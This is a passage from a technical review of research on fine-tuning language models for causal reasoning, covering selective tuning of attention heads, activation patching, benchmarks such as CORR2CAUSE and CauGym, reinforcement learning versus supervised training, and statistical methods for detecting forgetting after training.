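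They checked this by removing components. Removing the ten most important heads lowered the probability of the model's original next word by 30–60%, while removing ten random heads lowered it by at most 2%.

They then read 167 wrong answers from Google's Gemma2-9B. In 74% of them, the model had used a wrong or irrelevant fact, although a suitable one was usually among its five most probable continuations. The model seemed to have learned the right fact but selected the wrong one. They therefore trained only the 32 heads most involved in retrieving facts and the one MLP most involved in selecting between them.

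On StrategyQA, the question set used for training, this raised accuracy from 70.7% to 80.3%, while fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 79.0%. For Llama2-7B, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 78.5% with selective tuning and 77.3% with full fine-tuning. Selective tuning also hurt Llama's accuracy on three other question sets less than full fine-tuning did, though accuracy still fell on two of them.

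These results show that training a small part of the model can be enough, but not that it has to be this part. The researchers compared important heads with random ones when they removed heads, but not when they trained them, so training any 32 heads and one MLP might have worked as well. They also used a learning rate five times higher for selective tuning than for full fine-tuning, which could account for a difference of just over one point. When they repeated the experiment with two other training sets, selective tuning of Gemma again scored about a point higher. The published Llama results for those two sets are identical, so at least one of them must be a mistake.

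### Finding a gain and reproducing it by training

In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) measured where the gain from fine-tuning is located and, separately, whether training there reproduces it. Asiaee fine-tuned Pythia-410M, an even smaller model, separately on three sets of questions: GSM8K; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; and PubMedQA, which has biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe.

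Asiaee then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same prompt and copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original. Asiaee ranked the model's 408 components (384 attention heads and 24 MLPs) by how much copying each one's activations raised the log-probability of the correct answer, then copied the activations of the highest-ranked ones together.

Measuring the group directly is important because the individual scores don't add up to the group's effect. Suppose one component feeds a second, which alone determines the output. Copying either one produces the whole gain, so their separate scores add up to twice the gain from copying both. Components that hurt performance when copied alone can also help when copied with others. On GSM8K, copying all the heads recovered about 73% of the gain and copying all the MLPs made the model considerably worse than the original, but copying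 both recovered 100%.

The next table shows the gain in average log-probability per answer token, and how much of it the highest-ranked components recovered. The last column is the part of the gain that comes from the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer.

| | Gain | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 16 | Part from the end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.21 | 22% | 34% | 69% | 6% |
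| MMLU | 3.82 | 74% | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| PubMedQA | 8.38 | 92% | 103% | 102% | 62% |

Five of 408 components recovered 93% of the gain on MMLU, but they mostly account for a change in format rather than in knowledge. An MMLU answer is only a letter followed by the end-of-sequence token, and 89% of the gain came from learning to stop after the letter. The fine-tuned model chose the right letter 23.9% of the time, compared with 22.7% before training and 25% for guessing.

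PubMedQA has a similar problem, because the fine-tuned model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions. On GSM8K, nearly all the gain came from the text of the solution, and it was spread over many more components. But the model solved only 3.5% of the problems, up from 2.0%, so giving the reference solutions higher probability had not made it much better at maths.

### Adapters of equal size

For the training test, Asiaee fitted small LoRA updates, or adapters, to the original model in five ways. Four of them trained a quarter, half or three quarters of its 24 layers. The fifth was ordinary LoRA, which trained every layer at a lower rank so that the number of trained weights was exactly the same. These are the average losses on test questions over all the sizes tried, where lower is better:

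| Layers trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the highest-ranked heads from patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| All (ordinary LoRA) | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |
| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Those whose weights changed most in full fine-tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| Those whose activations best separated the subject from others | 1.299 | 0.733 | 1.222 |

On GSM8K, adapters placed in the layers chosen by patching did worst. Full fine-tuning reduced the loss from 2.173 to 1.051. The adapters placed by patching achieved 77% of that reduction on average, compared with 84% for ordinary LoRA. On MMLU and PubMedQA, patching had the lowest average loss, but the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

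This is good evidence that patching scores don't automatically identify the best layers to train, though the experiment could have made better use of patching. Asiaee chose layers using only the scores of their attention heads, even though MLPs were often among the most important components. With more exact scores, MLPs made up an average of 4.7 of the top five components on GSM8K. The adapters also changed whole layers, including low-ranked heads. A fairer test would use the full ranking and train only the selected components.

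The result is compatible with CircuitLoRA's success. CircuitLoRA trained every layer, so it could make small changes wherever the task needed them, while Asiaee's adapters left at least a quarter of the layers unchanged. In the earlier example of two facts, an adapter that leaves out the early component can't make up for it in later components, but one that gives the early component a low rank might still succeed.

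### Two gaps between a patch and an adapter

Asiaee also proves a bound on how much worse an adapter can be than the fully fine-tuned model:

loss(adapter) ≤ loss(fine-tuned) + L(δ + ε)

The first gap, δ, is the average distance between the patched model's outputs and the fully fine-tuned model's outputs. It is small if copying the chosen activations reproduces the fine-tuned model's behaviour. The second gap, ε, is the average distance between the adapter's outputs and the patched model's outputs. It is small if the trainable weights can produce the activations that the patch inserts. L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs, and is √2 for the usual language-model loss.

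The proof uses the triangle inequality. The distance from the adapter to the fine-tuned model can't exceed the distance from the adapter to the patched model plus the distance from the patched model to the fine-tuned one. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the adapter's loss is at most about 0.21 higher.

Patching experiments give evidence only about δ. In the two-facts example, δ would be zero for the later component because copying its output works perfectly, but ε would be large because no change to its weights could supply the missing fact. Asiaee didn't measure either gap in the language models. The recovery percentages are related to δ but not equivalent to it, because two models can assign similar probabilities to the correct answer while differing in the rest of their output.

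A large gap doesn't prove that an adapter will fail, because the bound gives only an upper limit. An adapter might reach a low loss without imitating the patched model. On PubMedQA, the best adapters of every kind had a lower loss than the fully fine-tuned model. A small gap guarantees only that a good adapter exists, and training on a few hundred examples may not find it.

### Applying this to causal reasoning

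These studies tested factual recall, arithmetic, syntax, commonsense questions and general or biomedical knowledge, but none was designed to test causal reasoning. Wang, Wan and colleagues came closest when they trained on SocialIQA, which includes questions about how someone would feel as a result of an event. Selective tuning raised Gemma's accuracy on this dataset from 73.0% to 81.1%. However, a model can answer questions about such effects from general knowledge, without analysing any data.

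Patching is easiest to apply to an ability the model already has. For instance, an investigator could locate the components that use meaningful variable names by patching activations from a prompt with real names into one with invented names. Locating the components that use numbers would be harder, because GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answers when Cai and colleagues reversed the numbers in the Galton data. If two runs produce the same output, there is no difference to trace to particular components by patching between them.

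For an ability that a model lacks, an investigator could fine-tune the model and then compare it with the original, as Asiaee did. Cai and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral-7B would suit this, since its accuracy rose substantially. The investigator should score only the words that name the cause, because Cai and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to learning the output format, and the MMLU result shows how easily format can dominate. The investigator could then train adapters of equal size on the located components, on random components and throughout the model, and test all three with reworded rules and new variables.

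## Causal training that uses no attribution

Cai and colleagues did not train a control model on causal examples chosen without their diagnosis. Other researchers have trained models on causal problems without first measuring what the models relied on. Attribution is worth doing only if it leads to better results than this training does. Most of these researchers generate questions from artificial structural causal models, because a program can calculate the right answers and produce as many questions as they want.

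### An early failure to generalise

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, introduced the CORR2CAUSE benchmark mentioned earlier. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, rules out hidden variables, and proposes a causal relation. The relation is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list. Take the claim "A directly causes B" in two systems of three variables:

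- All three variables correlate, but A and C are independent once B is held fixed. Three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C. The claim is true in only one of them, so it is invalid.
- A and C are independent, and each correlates with B. Only A → B ← C fits, so the claim is valid.

Knowledge of the world is no help here. GPT-4 had an F1 of 29%, and accepting every claim would have scored 26%.

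Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned 17 models on about 206,000 examples and tested them on new questions, with and without small changes. For one test they reworded the proposed relation. For the other they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the right answer. These are F1 scores in per cent:

| | Original questions | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
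| RoBERTa-Large (best on the original questions) | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

After renaming, GPT2-Large did little better than a model that accepts everything. RoBERTa-Large failed mostly by rejecting valid claims. For claims about indirect causes, 91% of those it accepted were valid, but it accepted only 30% of the valid ones.

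The training data probably encouraged this. The full dataset uses only 65 different words and symbols, so a model could do well by learning which phrases and letters tend to go with which answer. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* later skipped fine-tuning and gave two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a separate prompt for each stage of the task.

### Seven tasks and five ways to train

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, built a more varied training set called CauGym. Its questions come from random causal graphs with ten variables, each either 0 or 1. The probability that a variable X equals 1 depends on its direct causes:

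P(X = 1) = sigmoid(b + Σᵢ wᵢ × causeᵢ)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Both b and the weights wᵢ are random. Some graphs have meaningful names, with either plausible or random relations, and others have four-letter nonsense names.

Of the seven tasks, one is to find the average effect of a treatment, and another is to find its effect on those who received it. Three involve separating the direct effect from the effect that goes through other variables, and the last two are to find bounds on the probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS).

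Chen and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They first gave it a little supervised training, which they call a cold start. They then continued in five ways, using 3,500 questions:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** used correct written solutions.
- **DPO and KTO** used fixed sets of good and bad solutions. DPO compares them in pairs, while KTO labels each one separately.
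- **PPO and GRPO** are online reinforcement learning, which means the model learns from its own new attempts. A program rewards right answers and the right format. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. PPO trains a second network to estimate what score to expect.

They tested the results on CaLM, an existing benchmark with the same seven tasks. An answer had to match the correct one exactly. These are the percentages correct:

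| | All seven tasks | Effect on the treated | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 27.2 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| After the cold start | 51.0 | 15.6 | 78.8 |
| DPO | 52.4 | 19.8 | 80.6 |
| KTO | 57.4 | 23.2 | 81.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.2 | 47.0 | 85.8 |
| PPO | 92.1 | 80.6 | 94.0 |
| GRPO | 93.5 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| OpenAI o3, no extra training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B), no extra training | 57.0 | 22.0 | 78.0 |

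GRPO and PPO did far better than the other methods. The comparison holds the number of questions constant, but GRPO and PPO used more computation per question because the model had to generate new answers throughout training.

The comparison with o3 is less informative, because the 14B model improved partly by learning the form of answer the benchmark requires. About 85% of the gain from the cold start came from the two tasks about bounds, where the original model had scored almost zero. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored zero on four of the seven tasks, which looks more like a mismatch of format or convention than a complete inability to do them.

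### A worked example with a doubtful answer

In one CauGym question, traffic congestion affects "appearance" and rainfall, and appearance affects temperature. The probability that appearance is high is 0.4358 when congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, for those with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if their congestion had been high.

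The effect of treatment on the treated compares what happened to a group with what would have happened to the same group otherwise. Here the group is those with low congestion. Nothing in the graph influences congestion, so there is no confounder, and the observed rate under high congestion also gives the rate this group would have had. The calculation is:

P(high appearance | low congestion) − P(high appearance | high congestion) = 0.4358 − 0.0511 = 0.3847

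Chen and colleagues give the answer as "yes, 0.3847" because the difference is positive. But that difference is the actual probability minus the hypothetical one. High congestion would have lowered the probability from 0.4358 to 0.0511, so the answer to the question as worded is no.

The template for these questions has the same wording, so the fault may affect the whole task. If so, the model learned a mistaken convention in training, and o3 lost marks for correct answers. But this would not explain the overall result, because GRPO averages 94% on the other six tasks and o3 about 60%.

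### Changing the questions

Chen and colleagues also altered the CaLM questions to test whether the models had learned more than a fixed wording. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the two methods averaged in each of the last two columns.

| | Cold start | Supervised | DPO and KTO | PPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 51.0 | 70.2 | 54.9 | 92.8 |
| Rephrased | 47.0 | 62.2 | 48.9 | 85.7 |
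| Rephrased, without naming the task | 33.9 | 39.5 | 30.9 | 89.6 |
| Two irrelevant facts added | 50.1 | 66.3 | 49.8 | 90.4 |
| Two necessary facts removed | 51.9 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 82.3 |
| Only questions with confounders | 39.2 | 53.9 | 38.6 | 83.6 |

The methods differ most in the third row. The original questions include an instruction that specifies which formula to use, such as "Consider the effect of treatment on the treated". Without this instruction, the supervised model lost 31 points and the models trained by online reinforcement learning lost three. The reinforcement learning models had learned to work out from the question which quantity it was about.

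Strangely, these models did better without the instruction than on questions that were merely rephrased. The rephrasing could have damaged the questions. In the published example, the rephrased congestion question omits the statement that congestion affects appearance, and without that link the effect should be zero. The version without the instruction keeps the link. Both versions ask whether the probability would have been lower, which makes "yes" the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored eight points higher on the rephrased questions than on the originals, as one would expect if rephrasing corrected some faulty questions.

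The test with missing facts is also weaker than it looks. Models were instructed to output "LACK_CONDITION" if they could not solve the question, and this was always the right response, so a model that gave it every time would have scored 100%. Adding questions with enough information, under the same prompt, would show whether a model can tell the two kinds apart.

Even so, rephrasing lowered scores much less in CauGym than in CORR2CAUSE. LLaMA2-7B lost 41 points in CORR2CAUSE, while the CauGym models lost about seven or eight. The CauGym losses were similar for supervised training and online reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't fully explain the difference. The CauGym models also wrote out their reasoning, most of them were larger, and they had trained on more varied text. The scores aren't strictly comparable either, since CORR2CAUSE uses F1 on yes-or-no questions and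 CauGym uses the percentage of exact answers.

### The value of meaningless names

In an experiment directly relevant to attribution, Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO training using only questions with meaningful names. Compared with training on all three kinds of name, accuracy on CaLM fell only from 93.5% to 89.1%, but accuracy on questions that didn't name the task fell from roughly 90% to 52.7%.

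This suggests that meaningless names make a model rely less on what names mean, the weakness that Cai and colleagues found by attribution. But Chen and colleagues included such names because earlier benchmarks had done so, and they did not measure what their model relied on. Researchers who follow this practice already have much of the remedy they would arrive at through attribution.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In another variant, Chen and colleagues removed the reward for formatting the reasoning correctly. They describe the loss of performance as marginal, yet accuracy on the same test fell to 65.1%. Scores on this test evidently depend a lot on the details of training, so several training runs with each set of names would give a better estimate.

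### When reinforcement learning doesn't help

CauGym's questions supply the few probabilities needed for the answer. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. They gave the language model a complete description of a ten-variable causal model, with every conditional probability, and asked for the distribution of one variable. The language model had to decide which probabilities mattered and combine them.

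In one of the easiest cases, the question is about v₁ under do(v₂ = 0). The direct causes of v₁ are v₂ and v₅. When v₂ is 0, the probability that v₁ is 0 is 0.83 if v₅ is 0 and 0.22 if v₅ is 1. Since v₅ is 0 with probability 0.49:

P(v₁ = 0 | do(v₂ = 0)) = 0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51 ≈ 0.52

Harder questions require summing over many more variables. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the right one after rounding.

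Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights, using 8,000 questions from one level of Pearl's hierarchy at a time. When the test questions came from the same level as the training questions, the better method was:

| | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Supervised | Reinforcement | Reinforcement |
| Intervention | Supervised | Reinforcement | Reinforcement |
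| Counterfactual | Supervised | Supervised | Supervised |

When the training and test questions came from different levels, reinforcement learning did better than supervised training for the 7B and 32B models. It also did better on more complex questions, but worse on simple ones.

However, the supervised models had to answer immediately, while the others could reason first. On association and intervention questions, the 32B model did better by reasoning with no extra training than by answering directly after supervised training. The main comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of writing out the steps. CauGym's comparison is fairer in this respect because its supervised examples included reasoning. GRPO still scored 23 points higher than supervised training there.

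Reinforcement learning failed when the model had rarely succeeded beforehand. Before training, the 3B model tried to add up the probabilities step by step but almost always made a mistake. After training, it usually guessed instead. On counterfactual questions, the models Lu and colleagues examined never set up the necessary calculation, which links the actual and hypothetical situations by giving them the same background variables. Explaining this method in the prompt made little difference.

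Early success matters because GRPO compares a model's attempts at a question with one another, so it has nothing to reinforce when all of them are equally wrong. Lu and colleagues had the model answer each question 32 times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, at least one will be right for about 81% of questions, but if the chance is 0.1%, that falls to about 3%. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, likewise conclude that success depends on whether the original model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour.

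Starting with easier questions can help. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained the 3B version of Qwen2.5 on causal models written as computer programs, with four-letter nonsense names. The model attempted each question, a program checked the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions. They began with two variables and moved up to four, six and eight, each time using the newly trained model to produce the next solutions.

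They compared this with three other schedules, including training only on the smallest systems and only on the largest. Each of the four schedules used 64,800 questions, and the gradual one worked best. It raised accuracy on new programs from 14.7% to 39.2%, close to the 44.7% scored by OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. These programs mostly follow fixed rules and need no arithmetic with probabilities, which may be another reason a 3B model could learn from them.

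The skill carried over only partly to programs about medicine. Accuracy there rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, but GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%, and Qwen3-4B, a newer model of similar size, scored 39.6% without causal training.

### Writing out the graph before answering

Another approach is to teach the model a procedure. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a method called CDCR-SFT to train models to write out a causal graph, reason through it step by step and then answer. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to generate examples from CLadder questions and kept 6,357 whose answers passed their checks. They then expanded these to 25,368 examples by listing each graph's variables and arrows in four orders.

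They compared the results with the best of five prompting methods and with models fine-tuned on the same questions and answers but without the graphs and reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy on CLadder and HaluEval, a test of whether a model can tell false or unsupported text from factual text.

| | CLadder, best prompt | CLadder, answers only | CLadder, graph and reasoning | HaluEval, best prompt | HaluEval, answers only | HaluEval, graph and reasoning |
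|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 92.4 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 47.0 | 42.1 | 50.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 67.6 | 92.8 | 46.9 | 49.1 | 51.7 |

The gains on CLadder are large, and Llama's 95.3% is slightly above the human score of 94.8% that Li and colleagues cite. They credit the graphs, but their comparison removes both the graphs and the written reasoning, so ordinary step-by-step solutions without a graph might have worked just as well. The small gain for Baichuan2 shows that the benefit depends heavily on the model.

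The claim about hallucinations is much weaker. Li and colleagues report an improvement of about 10%, but Llama's gain over the best prompting method was 3.2 points, and the DeepSeek model's was 0.2. Half the test texts are factual, so guessing would score 50%, and none of the trained models did much better. The test also measures whether a model recognises hallucinations in texts it is given, and a model could get better at that without hallucinating less itself.

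On WIQA, a set of questions about how a change would affect a process described in a text, three of the four models gained about three points over the best prompting method. There were only 212 questions, so the standard error of each score is also about three points. The fourth model, Baichuan2, gained 16.5 points, from 33.5% to 50.0%.

### The missing experiment

General causal training can produce large gains on questions like those in the training set, and sometimes on reworded ones. None of these studies includes a model trained on examples chosen by attribution, and their scores aren't comparable with those of Cai and colleagues' model because the models, questions and amounts of training all differ.

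A direct test would start with one model and a large pool of causal problems. The pool should include real, misleading and meaningless names, raw tables of numbers as well as finished analyses, and several wordings of each task. The researchers would measure the model's attribution scores, then make four copies of it:

1. **Attribution-chosen data:** 3,500 problems from the pool, selected to correct the weaknesses that the scores revealed.
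2. **Random causal data:** 3,500 problems drawn at random from the same pool.
3. **General reasoning data:** 3,500 problems in mathematics and logic, with answers that a program can check.
4. **No training.**

The first three copies should have the same training method, number of training steps and amount of generated text. All four should see a few examples of the answer format in the prompt, so that learning the format isn't mistaken for learning to reason. The test should use new variables, new wordings and tables with enough information to determine the answer.

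Each kind of training also needs several runs. With 1,000 test questions and accuracy around 80%, chance alone could easily produce a three-percentage-point difference between two models, even without variation between training runs.

Attribution would add little computation. Cai and colleagues needed about 540 answers per model, from 135 cases of each of four versions of the prompt. Lu and colleagues' 7B model generated 1.92 million answers during reinforcement learning (7,500 steps, eight questions per step and 32 answers per question). The greater burden is the time people spend interpreting the scores and designing the examples, which a fair comparison would report.

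The researchers would then measure attribution again in all four copies. There is some evidence that the training method alone can change what an answer depends on. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) analysed how the instruction, the model's thinking, its reasoning steps and its answer affect one another. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards came closer to the ideal causal structure than models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Without the second measurement, a researcher might conclude that the choice of examples caused a change that any training of that kind would have produced.

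For the weakness that Cai and colleagues found, the targeted scores would be CAD and the match with the reversed graph. The main possible results are:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Attribution-chosen data gives the highest accuracy on new tests, and the targeted scores improve most | Favours attribution |
| Attribution-chosen data gives the highest accuracy, but the targeted scores improve no more than with random data | The selection helped, but probably not by correcting the diagnosed weakness |
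| The targeted scores improve most with attribution-chosen data, but accuracy is no higher than with random data | The training changed what the model relied on, but that wasn't what limited its accuracy |
| Attribution-chosen and random causal data do equally well, and both beat general reasoning data | Causal training helps, and attribution adds nothing |
| All three kinds of training do equally well, and better than none | The gain comes from practice at reasoning in general |

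Only the first result would support the full argument for attribution-guided training. The second would still be useful to someone who only wants higher accuracy, but a way of choosing examples that needs less computation might work too. Training a fifth copy on the kinds of problem the original model most often got wrong would test this.

Choosing examples by attribution is most likely to outperform random sampling when the training set is small. Suppose 5% of the problems in the pool have misleading names. A random sample of 1,200 would contain about 60 of them, which may be too few, while a researcher guided by attribution could include several hundred. A random sample of 60,000 would contain about 3,000, so choosing carefully would matter much less.

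Generating 60,000 problems is easy for artificial causal models but not for causal questions about ordinary text, such as what delayed a construction project. Zhao and colleagues found only a few training sets for such questions, each limited to a specific task. They also found little use of reinforcement learning, even though many of the answers are easy to check.

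## Whether other abilities survive the training

Training a model on causal questions can make it worse at other things, because the changed weights apply to every prompt. Cai and colleagues report that their fine-tuned Mistral-7B showed no catastrophic forgetting. To test a claim like this, we need to decide which abilities matter, how large a loss is acceptable, and what to compare the model with.

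The abilities at risk include:

- **Other causal tasks**, such as judging whether one event in a story caused another.
- **Unrelated tasks**, such as mathematics, programming and recalling facts.
- **General behaviour**, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

The acceptable loss depends on how people will use the model. Someone who only wants it to interpret LiNGAM results may not mind if it scores two points lower on trivia. But a model that goes from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing 97% complies with three times as many of them.

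Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, using the same prompts and settings, would show whether its other abilities have declined. A further comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same amount of non-causal text would show whether any decline comes from the causal examples or from fine-tuning in general.

### Three tests with identical scores

Cai and colleagues compared their model with the original on three tasks:

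| Task | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two statements are causally related | 4,000 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Choose which of two statements is the cause or effect of a third | 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Decide whether two words in a text describe a cause and its effect | 2,596 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

All three tasks are causal. There are no reported tests of unrelated tasks or general behaviour, so the evidence covers only one of the three kinds of ability.

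These tests also leave little room for forgetting, because each question has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a formula for the share of answers that a model really knows, assuming that it guesses at random otherwise. With accuracy a and k options, it is

(ka − 1) / (k − 1)

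This gives 36%, 52% and 24% for the three tasks. On the third, a model that retained nothing relevant would score only 12 points lower.

The identical scores could mean that the model kept its abilities while its answers changed, or that the training hardly affected its answers to these prompts. Running the original model twice by mistake would also produce identical scores.

The matching scores are some evidence that few answers changed. Suppose gains and losses were equally likely. If the training had changed whether 10% of the answers were right, the scores, rounded to two decimals, would match on all three tasks only about 16% of the time. If it had changed 1% of them, the scores would match about 60% of the time.

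A LoRA adapter can have a large effect on some prompts and almost none on others. With a rank of 8, the adapter's matrix A has eight rows, and each measures how far the input vector points in one direction. If the input is at right angles to all eight, the adapter adds nothing. The training prompts all contained LiNGAM results, so the adapter may have learned to respond mainly to features of those results, which the three tests lack.

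That would be a good outcome for these tasks, but we would learn little from it about prompts that resemble the training examples more closely, such as a request to interpret another statistical test.

### Comparing the answers one by one

If we treat the two scores on the 2,000-question task as independent, the standard error of their difference is

√(2 × 0.76 × 0.24 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0135

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 2.6 points, so the test could easily miss a loss of two points.

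But the scores aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the loss of accuracy is (b − c)/N, where N is the number of questions. If the model's underlying accuracy hasn't changed, gains and losses are equally likely, and the standard error of the loss is √(b + c)/N. When 10% of 2,000 answers change in these ways, the margin falls from 2.6 points to 1.4.

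For example, suppose 115 answers went from right to wrong and 85 from wrong to right, a loss of 1.5 points. The paired test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, fairly strong evidence of a real loss. Treating the scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.14, which most researchers would dismiss as noise. Kübler and colleagues found that paired tests could detect losses as small as 0.3%.

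They also warn that answers can change without any training. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer processes at the same time, so the same model can give different answers even with random sampling turned off. An investigator should therefore run the original model twice and count the answers that change.

Counting gains and losses separately is also useful because, as Harmon and colleagues point out, remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Accuracy could be 0.76 both before and after training even if there were 100 losses and 100 gains.

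Some apparent losses are just lucky guesses that the model failed to repeat. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these:

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

This correction is probably too small. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions by reliably answering 73.3% of them and picking at random on the other 26.7%, and training doesn't change which questions it can answer. If it picks afresh each time, 5% of all answers (26.7% × ¼ × ¾) will go from right to wrong by chance, but the formula subtracts only 1.3%. The formula spreads the later mistakes over all the questions, although they occur only where the model picks at random. Harmon and colleagues may therefore overestimate forgetting somewhat.

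### Measuring changes that scores can miss

A model's probabilities can shift a good deal without changing its answers. Asiaee defines off-domain interference as the average absolute change in a model's score on subjects other than the target. The score can be the log-probability of the correct answer. Suppose we train a model on the maths problems in GSM8K and then check it on two other sets of questions:

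| | Change on half the questions | Change on the other half | Average change | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| PubMedQA | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | +0.1 | 0.3 |

The interference is 0.3, although the model has improved slightly on average. The measure counts improvements as well as losses, so it shows how much the training changed the model's performance but not whether the change was harmful. It would be a good way to check whether Cai and colleagues' adapter affected results on the three causal tests at all.

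Asiaee used it to study activation patching. When different sets of components recovered the target skill equally well, those chosen by their patching scores caused less interference than random ones or those whose activations had changed most. But locating a skill doesn't by itself prevent side effects. Asiaee also proves that if fine-tuning has changed only certain components, copying all of their activations reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, including any damage to other subjects.

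### Showing that a loss is small

Failing to detect a loss of ability is a much weaker result than showing that any loss is small. A 20-question test would almost never detect a two-point drop in score, so a researcher could report no forgetting just by running a small test.

A better approach is to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and check whether the data rule out anything larger. With 95% confidence, the true loss is below

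observed loss + 1.645 × standard error

For the 2,000-question task, if the scores were exactly equal and 10% of the answers changed, this limit would be about 1.2 points, low enough to rule out a two-point loss but not a one-point loss. However, Cai and colleagues report scores to only two decimals, so rounding could hide a loss of almost one point, which would raise the limit to just over two points.

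Ruling out small losses takes many questions. Suppose the training did no harm but changed 10% of the answers. An investigator using a paired test would need about 6,200 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point loss, or about 22,600 if they treated the scores as independent.

### Mathematics after causal training

Chen and colleagues, who trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the CauGym questions, also tested it on three sets of maths problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

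| | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.8 | 86.7 | 37.5 | 72.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.8 | 89.2 | 39.7 | 74.2 |
| DPO | 92.6 | 84.3 | 37.8 | 71.5 |
| KTO | 93.2 | 88.0 | 36.8 | 72.6 |
| PPO | 92.4 | 85.5 | 40.4 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 92.4 | 85.5 | 40.8 | 72.9 |

They conclude that causal training doesn't harm mathematical ability, because no method changed the result by as much as two points. This is true of the averages across tests, but GRPO gained 3.3 points on Minerva Math and DPO lost 2.4 on AMC 2023.

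The AMC scores are all multiples of 1/83, so that test probably had 83 questions, and DPO's loss equals two questions. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% margin is about 10 points on AMC and 3 points on MATH 500. The results make a severe loss of mathematical ability very unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

Maths is one of the abilities this training was least likely to damage, because the CauGym questions themselves require arithmetic and written reasoning. A test of factual recall or instruction following would have been a better check for side effects.

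Other causal training has done clearer harm, sometimes to skills very close to the one being trained. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on causal questions with DPO, its accuracy on the causal benchmark CaLM fell from 15.1% to 6.7%. Training with GRPO instead raised it to 51.1%. Causal consistency feedback made Hüyük and colleagues' model much worse at questions about a cancer treatment not covered in training.

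The evidence of harm to less closely related tasks is weaker. After training on CLadder answers alone, three of Li and colleagues' four models recognised hallucinations less well than the original models did with the best prompt. But the original models did little better than guessing, so they had little ability to lose.

### Why forgetting happens

A model uses the same weights for many tasks. Fine-tuning changes them to reduce the loss on the new examples, and that loss does not penalise the model for getting worse at other tasks. If a weight helps with both causal questions and French grammar, training on causal questions will adjust it to improve the causal answers, even if the model's French grammar gets worse.

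Small adapters limit the damage to other abilities by restricting which changes are possible. But a low rank limits the number of directions in which the adapter acts, not the size of its effect. If many kinds of prompt share one of those directions, even a rank-8 adapter can affect them all.

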